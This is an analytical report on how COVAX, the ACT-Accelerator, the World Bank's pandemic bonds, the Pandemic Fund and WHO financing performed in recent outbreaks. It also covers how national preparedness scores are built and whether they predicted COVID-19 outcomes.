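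Norway and South Africa commissioned an external evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator in July 2022, and the consultants had three months to complete it. They drew on more than 100 interviews, 71 survey responses and 13 written submissions, according to the Norwegian government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*.

Readers drew different conclusions from the external evaluation of ACT-A. JCIE's *ACT-Aの外部評価を公表 おおむね高評価の一方、今後の教訓も* (2022), a summary by a Japanese policy institute, reported mostly favourable opinions of the partnership's structure and work, along with problems with targets, funding and logistics. Usher's *ACT-A* (2022), an article in *The Lancet*, called the evaluation "a devastating verdict". Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* quoted the evaluation's conclusion that "a different model for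 pandemic response will be needed in future".

These readings are compatible, because people can admire what the agencies improvised in a few weeks without wanting to rely on it again. The agencies disputed some of the details. WHO's *External Evaluation of the Access To COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A)* (2022) notes that the consultants corrected factual errors two weeks after publication, and includes an addendum of comments from the partners. In its formal response, WHO (2022) acknowledged the report's limitations but valued its interviews with countries in Africa, South America and Asia that earlier reviews had often overlooked.

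### How COVAX was meant to work

Under COVAX, rich and poor countries were to buy vaccines together and share them according to need. Its purchasing scheme, the COVAX Facility, had 193 participants. Some were self-financing, meaning they paid for their own doses. The designers hoped rich countries would join as insurance in case the vaccines they had ordered directly from companies failed. Donors paid for the other 92 participants, all lower-income economies, through a fund called the COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC).

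The fund's name came from an earlier scheme for pneumococcal vaccine, which had guaranteed a market to any manufacturer whose product met the standard. For COVAX, Gavi signed advance purchase agreements with individual companies rather than offering a general guarantee. It committed to buy a set number of doses of each vaccine if regulators and WHO approved it. These agreements assured manufacturers of a buyer while trials were still running and gave COVAX a place in the queue for doses. Gavi spread its orders among several vaccines because nobody knew which would work.

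The division of labour was as follows:

- CEPI funded development and some manufacturing.
- Gavi raised money for purchases, negotiated contracts and administered the Facility.
- WHO set the principles for sharing doses and coordinated advice to countries.
- UNICEF bought and shipped the doses under Gavi's contracts, together with PAHO in Latin America.

This differed from routine vaccination, where UNICEF runs the tender and deals with the manufacturers. *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation commissioned by Gavi's board, found that the division between CEPI and Gavi suited each agency's strengths, but that neither had experience of making deals on this scale or at this speed. The lines of authority at the top were less clear. An interview study, *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’*, found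 that meeting minutes showed persistent confusion about how COVAX related to Gavi's board.

Under WHO's allocation rule, every country would be offered enough doses for the most vulnerable 20% of its population before any country received more. A joint task force of Gavi and WHO staff ran an algorithm to divide each batch, and an independent group reviewed the results. The task force often learned of small, unpredictable deliveries at short notice. It carried out 14 allocation rounds in 2021, each in a different way, and made 13 further adjustments.

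Until September 2021, COVAX's allocation rule also did not account for vaccines that countries had obtained elsewhere. Britain, which had given a first dose to about 20% of its people by February, was allotted 270,000 COVAX doses for April to June. Many low-income countries had still not reached 10% by the end of the year. Self-financing countries with one type of contract could order enough for half their population.

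Gavi and WHO officials disagreed about changing the rule, partly because Gavi had legal obligations to every participant. From the seventh round, they favoured countries with low coverage. Several people told Cooper and colleagues that the change should have come sooner. A merged agency might have resolved the disagreement faster, but it would have had the same contracts with the self-financing countries.

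### The doses needed and the doses delivered

The population of the 92 economies follows from a figure in RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). By the end of 2023, 2.2 billion people there had completed their first course of vaccination, or 57% of the population. At two doses each, vaccinating 20% of that population would have required:

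2.2 billion ÷ 0.57 ≈ 3.86 billion people

3.86 billion × 20% × 2 doses ≈ 1.54 billion doses

COVAX's target for these economies in 2021 was only 950 million doses. India probably explains most of the gap, because its roughly 1.4 billion people came under separate allocation rules. Without India, the same calculation gives about 980 million doses, before allowing for waste or single-dose vaccines.

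The first exported COVAX doses reached Ghana on 24 February 2021. The table averages each total over the roughly ten months from that date to the end of December.

| | Doses | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for 20% of all 92 economies | 1.54 billion | 151 million |
| Needed for 20% without India | 0.98 billion | 96 million |
| Target for the 92 economies | 0.95 billion | 93 million |
| Delivered to the 92 economies | 0.83 billion | 82 million |
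| Target for all participants | 2 billion | 196 million |
| Delivered to all participants | 0.96 billion | 94 million |

On paper, COVAX came close to its target for the poorer group, but the monthly averages don't show when the doses arrived. In the first six weeks, COVAX delivered 38 million doses, or about 27 million a month. Cooper and colleagues describe deliveries to the poorer group as small and sporadic until the end of June, rising slowly from July to September, and increasing sharply only in the last three months. A person who got a first dose in late December could not be fully vaccinated by the end of the year.

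The late deliveries hurt low-income countries most, because COVAX supplied 79% of the doses they received in 2021. Lower-middle-income members of the group, excluding India, got 38% of their doses from COVAX and had more success getting them from other sources.

### Money, rich buyers and the export halt

Gavi could sign a binding contract only if it had the money to back it. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion to the AMC, but Gavi had received just $400 million. Its audit and finance committee had at first barred it from using its core funds to cover the gap, so it signed non-binding letters with some companies. By the end of the year it had binding agreements with only two suppliers, for 200 million doses from the Serum Institute of India and 170 million from AstraZeneca.

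Gavi has argued that a lack of cash delayed its deals, but Cooper and colleagues were not convinced. Some senior insiders told them that a lack of money had never delayed a finished deal, though others disagreed. Large agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson also came months after Gavi had substantial funds. Donors' parliaments would not have approved money any faster for a single agency. A reserve that COVAX could risk on unproven vaccines would have helped somewhat, but Gavi could have held one without a merger.

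Competition from rich countries mattered more. By August 2020 the United States had rights to 800 million doses from at least six developers, while COVAX had only its first agreement with the Serum Institute. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. COVAX's designers had expected rich countries to make their own deals as well, but underestimated how fast and how much those countries would buy. By the time the design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy through COVAX.

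COVAX was also a less profitable customer. It paid an estimated $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, compared with an average of $20.85 in high-income countries. Most of its contracts had no enforceable delivery dates. Many of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed believed that manufacturers had served richer customers first, but no company has admitted it. Outsiders can't easily check because few contracts are public. *The devil's in the detail*, a review of pandemic financing, cites Transparency International's finding that companies and governments had released only 6% of vaccine contracts, nearly all with passages blacked out.

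Health Policy Watch reported that African governments with money to buy vaccines could not get them either, which suggests that more cash alone would not have solved the problem. Cooper and colleagues doubt that COVAX could have won a bidding war even with more money from the start. A single global agency would have had to compete with the same buyers.

Rich countries eventually gave COVAX some of the doses they had bought, and donations made up about half of its deliveries in 2021. Gavi had long discouraged donated vaccines and had no procedures ready for them. Each donation needed an agreement between Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer, and some doses arrived so close to their expiry date that countries refused them. The largest offer, which was more useful, came in June 2021, when the United States arranged for Pfizer to produce 500 million doses specifically for COVAX. It doubled the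 number in September. COVAX itself paid for part of this supply.

COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. In 2020 Gavi paid it $300 million in advance to build capacity to produce vaccines for poorer countries, at a price of $3 a dose. The Gates Foundation bore the risk. The company was supposed to supply 64% of the doses in COVAX's first three allocation rounds. Then a deadly second wave hit India, and in April 2021 the government halted vaccine exports. Most of the Serum Institute's output that year stayed in India.

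Cooper and colleagues still consider the choice of supplier reasonable. The Serum Institute had supplied Gavi for years, its vaccines were easy to store, and few if any other companies could promise as many doses so early. But the danger was foreseeable, because UNICEF had already had similar trouble buying protective equipment from India. A single agency would probably have chosen the same company, and it could not have overruled India's government.

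The export halt also saved lives in India, itself one of the 92 economies, during one of the worst waves of the pandemic. It was a disaster for COVAX, since African countries that depended on these doses had to wait while Gavi looked for other suppliers. The halt's net effect on lives is the difference between how many the doses saved in India and how many they would have saved elsewhere, and it is hard to know how large that was.

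Manufacturers also insisted on protection from lawsuits over side effects. Governments had to accept the liability before they received doses, and COVAX set up a fund to compensate people harmed by the vaccines. These terms caused the most trouble for refugees and others whom national programmes might miss. COVAX had reserved 5% of its AMC funding for these groups, but the relief agencies that were to vaccinate them could not accept the liability, and companies were slow to waive the requirement. Merging Gavi with WHO would not have changed what the manufacturers demanded. Cooper and colleagues recommend that, before the next pandemic, WHO, the World Trade Organization or a similar body assess how to deal with manufacturers' liability without shifting it to poorer countries or relief agencies.

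### The tasks that fell between agencies

Vaccination requires refrigerators, syringes and people to give the injections. From 2020 to mid-2021, Gavi assumed that other partners would provide these. The World Bank had announced a programme of $12 billion, later $20 billion, for buying and rolling out vaccines, and UNICEF and WHO had staff in the countries receiving them. Gavi contributed $150 million for cold storage and technical advice in September 2020. It knew then that the World Bank's money would arrive only after the first doses.

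Many countries then lacked the money to use the vaccines they received. In June 2021, after months of concern, Gavi approved $775 million for delivery, but countries could access only a small part of it by the end of the year. Delivery was also harder because Gavi had planned for ordinary refrigerators, while Pfizer's vaccine, which became COVAX's main supply, needed ultra-cold freezers. UNICEF eventually shipped 800 of these freezers to 70 countries.

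Underfunded delivery is the cause of slow vaccination that can most clearly be blamed on the division of labour, because each partner could point to another that was supposed to pay. A single agency with a budget for the whole process would have known that it had to pay for delivery, though it might still have spent too much on vaccines and too little on vaccinators. But countries had too few doses for most of 2021, so better funding for delivery would have helped less early in the year than later, when supply was rising.

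The partners closed part of the gap in 2022 by coordinating more closely, without merging. They set up a joint team for 34 countries where fewer than 10% of people had been vaccinated, and its staff represented the team rather than their own employers. According to RTI International, full vaccination in the countries the team supported rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023. Vaccines were also plentiful by then, so the increase cannot all be credited to the team.

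It was also unclear who was responsible for technology transfer, in which a company teaches another manufacturer to make its vaccine. CEPI, which funded development, or Gavi, which bought vaccines, could have taken this on, but neither did much apart from the Serum Institute deal. Brazil's government signed its own agreements with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac, and invested about $350 million to make the AstraZeneca transfer possible. The two agreements supplied 55% of Brazil's doses in 2021, while COVAX supplied 3%.

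Critics wanted COVAX to make such transfers a condition of its contracts, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that COVAX had the bargaining power to do so. Brazil already had capable factories and enough money to upgrade them. A single agency responsible for both development and purchasing might have tried harder to arrange transfers, but it would have needed willing companies and, in places without a vaccine industry, several years of investment.

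### Estimating the lives saved and lost

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They left out China. Their model divides each population by age and follows people as they become infected, recover and lose immunity. For each country, the researchers adjusted the transmission rate until the model matched observed deaths. They then reran it without vaccines, keeping the underlying transmission rate the same, and compared the results.

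The researchers estimated from officially reported COVID-19 deaths that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths. Because many countries register deaths poorly, they also made an estimate from excess deaths, the number above what would be normal without a pandemic. That estimate was 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Most of the benefit came from protecting vaccinated people rather than from slowing the spread.

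They also modelled what would have happened if every country in the AMC group had fully vaccinated 20% of its eligible population by the end of the period. In the model, 41 countries missed this target, and meeting it would have prevented about 156,900 more deaths, including 81,750 in low-income countries. The low-income figure is 45% of the roughly 180,000 deaths that vaccines did prevent in those countries, though the paper's abstract describes it as 45% of deaths. It is about 7.5% of the estimated 1.09 million pandemic deaths there through early December 2021.

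Setting the target at only 20% may have led to more deaths than failing to meet it. WHO wanted 40% coverage in every country by the end of 2021, and Watson and colleagues estimate that reaching this would have saved another 599,300 lives, almost four times as many as reaching 20%. By 8 December 2021, 45.5% of the world's population had received two doses, so an even distribution could have brought every country above 40%. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of the early campaigns, criticises the 20% target as too low to control the virus.

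The model may exaggerate the lives saved, because without vaccines governments would probably have kept restrictions longer and people would have been more careful. In countries without good death records, the excess deaths come from another model, built by *The Economist*. Using reported deaths instead of excess deaths lowers the estimate of deaths prevented in low-income countries from about 180,000 to about 20,000. Gavi, WHO and the Gates Foundation were among the study's funders, though according to the paper they had no part in the analysis.

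The estimate of 156,900 deaths also leaves out much of the harm from late delivery. To reach 20%, the researchers multiplied each country's actual vaccinations throughout the year by a constant. If most of a country's vaccinations came in November, most of the hypothetical extra ones did too. The estimate therefore measures deaths from too few vaccinations, but not how many deaths the same number of vaccinations would have prevented in March. One participant in the COVAX interview study recalled that by the time vaccines reached African countries, most people there had already been exposed to the virus, and many saw little point in being vaccinated.

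### After COVAX

By early 2022, COVAX had contracts for up to four billion doses of ten vaccines, but demand was falling. It had to renegotiate orders that could have cost it several billion dollars. RTI International notes that the renegotiations may make manufacturers warier of multilateral buyers in the next pandemic. COVAX delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries before it closed in 2023, according to *Lessons from COVAX* (2026) by Itad, one of the firms that evaluated COVAX.

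The UN Foundation's *Key Takeaways from the ACT-Accelerator* calls the partnership "a time-bound solution to a permanent challenge". WHO convened its successor, the interim Medical Countermeasures Network, to keep the agencies coordinated while states negotiated a lasting arrangement. The network's members include many of the same agencies, which still answer to their own boards and spend their own budgets. In 2024, members used the network to share out mpox vaccines in Africa.

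In the next emergency, mpox, vaccines took almost two years from the start of the outbreak to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19, according to GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). The comparison understates how badly the sharing of mpox vaccines went. About 11 of the 17 months for COVID-19 passed before any country had authorised a fully tested vaccine, but US regulators had approved an mpox vaccine in 2019, so none of the mpox wait was spent developing one. Part of the wait arose at a hand-off between agencies, because Gavi and UNICEF normally wait for WHO's approval before they buy a vaccine. WHO approved the first mpox vaccine only in September 2024, a month after it had declared an international emergency.

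## Paying for preparedness and response

At the start of an outbreak, responders need modest sums for fuel, tests and wages, long before anyone knows whether they will need hundreds of millions of dollars. The fastest sources of funding are also the smallest. The table lists the main sources in order of speed. The first three payment times come from WHO's *Allocations*, DevelopmentAid's *IFRC-DREF allocates 77.4 million Swiss francs globally in 2025* and CBPF, the reporting site of the UN's country-based pooled funds.

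| Source | Size | What releases the money | Time to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Nearly $30 million released in 2025 | WHO approves an emergency request | As little as 24 hours |
| Red Cross emergency fund | 77.4 million Swiss francs in 2025 | A national Red Cross or Red Crescent society applies | Less than 72 hours |
| UN humanitarian funds | Target of $1 billion a year for the central fund; separate funds in some countries in crisis | UN humanitarian officials approve a request | Usually within 72 hours of approval for the country funds |
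| Development banks | Tens of billions of dollars a year for all purposes | A government asks, and the bank agrees | Weeks for existing projects, often months for new ones |
| Donor pledges | Millions to billions of dollars | Governments respond to an appeal | Weeks to more than a year |

WHO can use its Contingency Fund without declaring an international emergency. In May 2026, for example, it released $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness. Donors pool their contributions and attach no conditions, so the money is flexible, but the fund is small. In 2025 WHO released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies but received only $10.6 million, according to its annual report, *Contingency fund for emergencies*. It had received $22 million in 2024. Norway gave almost half of the 2025 contributions, according to WHO's list of contributors. Donors pledged or paid more than $17 million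 in the first half of 2026, but WHO's mid-year update, *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026), still describes the balance as "critically low".

Development banks have far more money, but their projects take time to approve. The World Bank approved its first COVID-19 health projects, worth $1.9 billion, on 2 April 2020, nine weeks after WHO declared the emergency. Projects the Bank funded years before an emergency can help sooner. When Ebola struck eastern Congo in 2026, the central testing hub was a laboratory that a Bank project had helped establish, according to the World Bank (2026). Officials ran the national response from a centre that the same project had renovated.

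Donor pledges can be the largest source of funding, but they are the least predictable. In September, funding for the 2026 epidemic was still "slow and heavily dependent on emergency mobilisation", according to allAfrica's *Emergency Funding Alone Is Insufficient to End Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). That article republished Africa CDC's summary of an article in *The Lancet*. Pledged money may also not have arrived when it is needed, as Gavi found when it was trying to buy doses for COVAX in 2020.

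### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After Ebola in West Africa, the World Bank tried to replace pledges with insurance. In 2016 it launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) to help the poorest countries pay for their response to large outbreaks. The facility had a cash window, which held donors' money that a steering body could release at its discretion, and an insurance window, which would pay when an outbreak met conditions fixed in advance.

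In July 2017 the Bank obtained $425 million of cover, $320 million of it through bonds and the rest through similar contracts with insurers. Investors in such a bond pay up front and earn interest, and they get their money back unless the specified disaster happens, in which case they lose some or all of it. The riskier bonds paid 11.1 percentage points above Libor, then a standard interest rate, and the safer ones paid 6.5 points above it, according to GlobalCapital, a financial news site. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over the three years.

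World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the Bank's borrowing countries were growing exponentially, according to AIR Worldwide, an independent firm.

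Payments for Ebola rose in steps with the number of deaths. The journalist Karin Strohecker reported that 250 deaths would release $45 million, 750 deaths another $45 million, and 2,500 deaths the last $60 million. There also had to be deaths in more than one country.

The epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 had caused 481 confirmed deaths by 23 February 2019, according to Artemis, a news site about catastrophe insurance. It eventually killed more than 2,200 people, enough to qualify for a $90 million payout. But the insurance also required the disease to spread to a second country, and Uganda had too few cases to count, so it paid nothing. Neighbouring countries could not get money to prepare either, because the facility helped only countries that already had the disease.

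The cash window had no such rule. It gave $11.4 million for Congo's smaller outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the larger one in 2019. One instalment in May 2019 arrived within three days of approval, according to the World Bank (2019).

COVID-19 did trigger the insurance. If the outbreak's start is taken as 31 December 2019, the 12-week wait ended on 24 March 2020. AIR Worldwide then had to confirm growth using two weeks of data, which it did in mid-April. The steering body allocated the money on 27 April, 88 days after WHO had declared an international emergency, and the last transfers took until September. The payout was the maximum for a coronavirus, made up of all the riskier cover and a sixth of the safer cover:

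$150 million + (16.67% × $275 million) ≈ $195.84 million

The steering body divided this among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

The Bank notes that these countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the insurance was triggered, so in that sense the money came early. But reported cases are a poor measure where few people can get a test, and governments needed protective equipment before their hospitals filled. The insurance did pay out about $89 million more than donors put in. If no pandemic had struck before the bonds matured in July 2020, investors would have kept the premiums and the countries would have received nothing.

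Investors prefer strict, measurable conditions, and looser ones would have cost donors more. Insurance can therefore make sense for a rare catastrophe, but it is a poor way to pay for the first weeks of ordinary outbreaks, which are frequent and need little money. The division of labour did not cause this failure, since the Bank had chosen the triggers in close coordination with WHO. The Bank did not renew the insurance and closed the whole facility in April 2021.

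### How the Pandemic Fund works

The Pandemic Fund, which followed a year later, took a different approach and pays for preparedness.

In its announcement, the World Bank gave practical reasons for hosting the fund. It had the legal and financial systems to run such funds, long experience with them, and health projects in more than 100 developing countries. WHO would provide technical leadership and some of the secretariat's staff. Hosting the fund at WHO would also have created a conflict of interest, because WHO expected to carry out some of the projects and would have been judging its own applications. But the Bank has the same conflict, because it also carries out projects. Donors' wish for votes probably mattered at least as much as any of these reasons.

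A government or regional body applies together with an implementing agency, such as WHO or a development bank. The expert panel assesses the proposals, and the board chooses which to fund. The board's two-sided voting rule prevents donors from funding their favourite countries without the recipients' agreement.

The Pandemic Fund awarded $885 million to 47 projects in its first two rounds. In February 2026 it announced a third round of $499.6 million for 20 projects, bringing the total to about $1.4 billion for 128 countries. Applicants had asked for more than six times the money available, according to *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), a statement by the fund's board.

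The board also says that these grants mobilised $6.1 billion from international partners and $4 billion from the recipient governments, or about $7.20 for every dollar of grants. This figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much of this money the partners and governments would have spent anyway. A health ministry that was already planning to borrow for a laboratory could count the loan as co-financing. If three quarters of the money would have come without the fund, each dollar of grants would have attracted only about $1.80.

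Performance shows some signs of improvement. Countries with Pandemic Fund projects tracked 31 outbreaks against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. They met the target in 52% of these outbreaks, compared with 14% in the previous progress report. The sample is small, and the projects report their own results.

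### Pledges, needs and criticisms

By March 2026, 28 countries and philanthropies had committed nearly $3 billion to the fund. Devex reported at the start that the gap in outside money was $10.5 billion a year, which would have added up to about $39 billion between the fund's approval and March 2026. The commitments cover less than 8% of this. The grants and the $6.1 billion of international co-financing would together cover 19%, even if all the co-financing were new money.

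A panel that advised the G20 wanted the fund to become larger and faster, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025). The board has since agreed to simplify applications and accept them on a rolling basis. It is also introducing a tool to direct money to the countries most at risk. These changes should reduce delays, but the fund still cannot meet five sixths of demand.

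A more basic criticism is that the fund pays for preparedness, while countries in an outbreak need surge finance. The board's answer is its emergency procedure. On 29 May 2026, 12 days after WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola, the board made available up to $220.6 million for affected countries and others at risk. The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) shows that $175.7 million of this, about 80%, was money the board had already given to projects in those countries. The rest came from speeding up projects still in preparation.

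Redirecting money like this is sensible when the alternative is to wait for donors, and unlike the pandemic bonds, it can help a country before its first case. But it moves money from preparedness to response without adding much to the total, so a government that spends its laboratory grant on an emergency still needs the laboratory afterwards.

The fund's supporters argue that earlier spending reduces the need for surge finance. They point to Rwanda, which controlled its first outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, within three months in 2024. Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, credited community health workers, laboratories and hospitals that could switch to the new threat within days, according to KT Press's *Rwanda Uses Marburg Experience to Make Case for Pandemic Preparedness* (2026).

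Rwanda's experience is good evidence for investing early, but weaker evidence for a separate preparedness fund. Prime Minister Nsengiyumva stressed that Rwanda built this system for ordinary health care, not for Marburg. Donors could have supported much of it through general health aid. The founders would answer that general health budgets tend to neglect preparedness, which may be true in countries that run their health systems less well than Rwanda. Rwanda also chaired the fund's board until June 2026, so Nsengiyumva was not a neutral witness.

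Grants for health care in general are becoming scarcer. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* that experts expect development banks to become the main outside funders of national health systems. Civil society groups warn that countries may end up replacing grants with debt on terms the public cannot see. Borrowing for preparedness is a particularly hard choice for a poor country, because it repays the whole debt while its neighbours share the benefit of containing an outbreak.

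### WHO's budget and the loss of the United States

States' dues, known as assessed contributions, depend mainly on the size of their economies, and WHO can spend them on anything in its approved budget. It cannot spend most of the larger voluntary gifts as freely. WHO may therefore have plenty of money for polio but not enough to pay someone to read outbreak reports. Its total budget can look adequate even when it has too little money that it can redirect in an emergency.

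States have begun to change this. In 2022 they agreed to raise their dues in stages to half of WHO's core budget by the end of the decade, and in May 2025 they approved a 20% increase. By then the United States had given notice that it would leave WHO. President Trump said it was leaving because WHO had mishandled COVID-19 and the United States paid too much.

The withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026, hurt WHO in two ways. The United States had owed 22% of all dues, and it had also been one of the largest voluntary donors. In 2022 and 2023 it gave WHO nearly $1.3 billion, most of it voluntary. A simple calculation shows how much of the agreed increase in dues the withdrawal wipes out. If the other members pay 20% more but do not take over the American share, total dues come to:

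78% × 1.2 ≈ 94% of their former level

A reform meant to give WHO more flexible money therefore leaves it with slightly less than before, and WHO has also lost voluntary contributions.

The damage began before the United States legally left WHO, because it had already stopped paying. WHO met only about half of its output targets for 2025, according to UN News' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026). The report attributes the shortfall to financial pressure and internal restructuring, and does not separate the American cuts from those of other donors.

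Dividing the money among separate funds mainly protects against a donor's quarrel with one organisation. When the United States left WHO, it did not automatically leave Gavi, CEPI or the Pandemic Fund, as it would have done if a single agency had held all the money. Separate funds give much less protection when a donor decides to spend less on global health, because it can cut its contributions to each one. Gavi too is short of money.

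### Money on the first day

Some economists and health officials now want "day zero" finance, money that donors or banks commit in advance so that buyers can spend it as soon as a pandemic begins. Buyers would use it mainly to order vaccines, tests and drugs before regulators have approved them, as rich countries did in 2020.

The World Bank's vaccine programme of October 2020 would initially pay only for a vaccine that the borrowing country had authorised. The vaccine also needed approval from either WHO and one regulator that WHO recognised as strict, or three such regulators in different regions. No vaccine met these conditions until January 2021, according to an article in the Oman Observer. Each body did its job, but the Bank had to wait for the regulators before it could pay, and meanwhile other buyers took the early doses. The delay can fairly be blamed on the hand-off between the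 regulators and the Bank, though the Bank could have removed it by changing its own rules.

Low- and middle-income countries signed purchase agreements later, which explains 60% to 75% of the delay in their deliveries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Getting the World Bank's New At-Risk Financing Plans Across the Finish Line*. The World Bank has been preparing a Day Zero Financing Framework that would let countries borrow to buy unapproved products. Britain backed the plan in September 2026, Newsroom America reported. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board has also called for day zero financing, according to BusinessDay's *…says pandemic risk outpacing investment in preparedness*.

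The difficulty is that a country that borrows to buy a vaccine still owes the debt if the vaccine fails. The Center for Global Development suggests that an expert panel choose the candidate vaccines, partly to protect officials from blame if one fails. It also wants countries that order early to get their doses first, without losing their claim to free ones later. That would encourage early orders, but it would also favour governments that can afford to borrow over those already deep in debt.

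The Bank could instead order vaccines before countries do and take the risk itself. Its main lending arm has earned about $1.5 billion a year that it can allocate, so the Center suggests capping possible losses at what the Bank could recover within a few years. The Center roughly estimates that $2.5 billion would buy 64 million courses of successful vaccines on average, enough for 5% of people in the poorest countries. That is about $39 a course, including money lost on vaccines that fail. A commitment of $1.5 billion could cover 34 million key health workers.

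Whether that is worth the risk depends on how likely a pandemic is. The Center puts the chance of one at least as bad as COVID-19 at 2% to 3% a year, or 18% to 26% over ten years. The Bank would lose money only if a pandemic came and its chosen vaccines failed or went unsold, so it does not have to spend $2.5 billion in advance. Its shareholders may still object to a loss of that size in a year when many borrowers are also in trouble.

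Gavi's chief executive can already commit up to $50 million from its First Response Fund without further board approval, according to Gavi (2026). The National Academy of Medicine reported that the G20's advisory panel wants development finance institutions to set up at least one surge facility, with a standby list of manufacturers and pooled buyers in each region.

Any such fund needs a rule for when to pay. The Center for Global Development published a proposal for a standby fund with published triggers, risk limits and regular drills. The pandemic bonds also had published triggers, but those were far too slow. A simpler rule would release the money when WHO declares an international emergency, which in 2020 would have meant 30 January instead of late April. But the payout would then depend on the Emergency Committee's advice. Governments hoping for money would press the committee to support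 a declaration, and those fearing travel bans would press it not to. The committee already found it hard to judge an outbreak on the evidence alone.

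## Monitoring whether the world is prepared

Donors who fund preparedness need to know which countries lack it and whether their money has helped. Finding out during an outbreak is too late, so governments, WHO and outside researchers score countries' preparedness in advance. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) had the broader job of judging the whole system, including the international bodies.

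### How countries get their scores

Every state bound by the International Health Regulations must report each year on how well it can carry them out. Officials fill in a WHO questionnaire with 35 indicators, grouped under 15 capacities such as surveillance, laboratories and border health. For each indicator they choose a level from 1 to 5, which WHO converts into a percentage, so level 3 becomes 60%. Each capacity's score is the average of its indicator scores, and the country's total is the average of its capacity scores.

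No outsider checks the answers, and a health minister may want a high score to reassure voters or a low one to support a request for grants. Averaging the scores also hides weak spots. A country that scores 100% for laboratories and 20% for border health gets the same average as one that scores 60% for both, although an infected traveller could enter the first unnoticed much more easily.

WHO and its partners introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in 2016 to add an outside opinion. A country's officials first score its preparedness themselves, then a team of foreign experts spends about a week reviewing the evidence with them and visiting sites. The two sides agree on final scores, again from 1 to 5, for 56 indicators in the current version. The team also lists the most urgent improvements. The outside experts make it harder for officials to overrate their country's preparedness,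 but the government has to request the evaluation and agree to the scores.

A third method is peer review, in which governments examine each other and make recommendations instead of giving scores. WHO began piloting a Universal Health and Preparedness Review in 2021. The Independent Panel found that governments had been slow to accept it, and thought a regional version might be more popular. An academic told the panel that heads of state listen to their neighbours more than to a global body. That is plausible, but a government also has a reason to review its neighbour leniently if it expects that neighbour to review it the following year.

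Outside groups can rank countries' preparedness without their governments' cooperation. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Governments could not negotiate their scores, but the method rewarded countries for publishing plans even if no one had rehearsed them.

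### Whether the scores predicted anything

The United States came first in the 2019 index with 83.5 points, more than twice the world average of about 40. At a press conference on 26 February 2020, President Trump cited the ranking as a sign that the country was ready for the coronavirus, which has since killed more than a million Americans.

Bollyky and colleagues (2022), writing in *The Lancet*, compared COVID-19 outcomes in 177 countries using data up to 30 September 2021. They examined infection rates and the infection fatality ratio (the share of infected people who died) separately, and adjusted for conditions that a government can't quickly change, such as the age of its population. The preparedness indices had no meaningful relation to either outcome. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other, though most of the variation between countries remained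 unexplained.

A year later Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, reported that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower mortality after all. They counted excess deaths, which include many COVID-19 deaths that officials never recorded, and compared each country's total with the number expected for its age structure.

Some invented numbers show how much these two corrections can matter. Suppose COVID-19 kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of younger people. Suppose also that a well-prepared country with an old population keeps infections to half the level of a badly prepared country with a young population.

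| | Old, well-prepared country | Young, badly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Share of people infected | 5% | 10% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 54 | 30 |
| Share of deaths that officials record | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded deaths per 100,000 | 49 | 6 |
| Expected deaths per 100,000 if 10% caught the virus | 108 | 30 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 1.0 |

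By recorded deaths, the well-prepared country looks eight times worse. After both corrections it looks twice as good.

This explains why early comparisons of raw death counts were misleading, but it only partly explains why the two studies disagree. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for age and used estimates that corrected for missed infections and deaths. One remaining difference is that the studies measured different outcomes. Preparedness might slightly reduce both infections and deaths per infection, and these effects could be too small to detect separately but large enough together to show up in total deaths.

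The source of the death estimates also mattered. Ledesma and colleagues relied mainly on a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, the relation disappeared. Many low-scoring countries have poor death records, so the finding depends heavily on how a model estimates the missing deaths. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative or had helped to create the index. The finding may still be right, but it is too fragile to settle the question.

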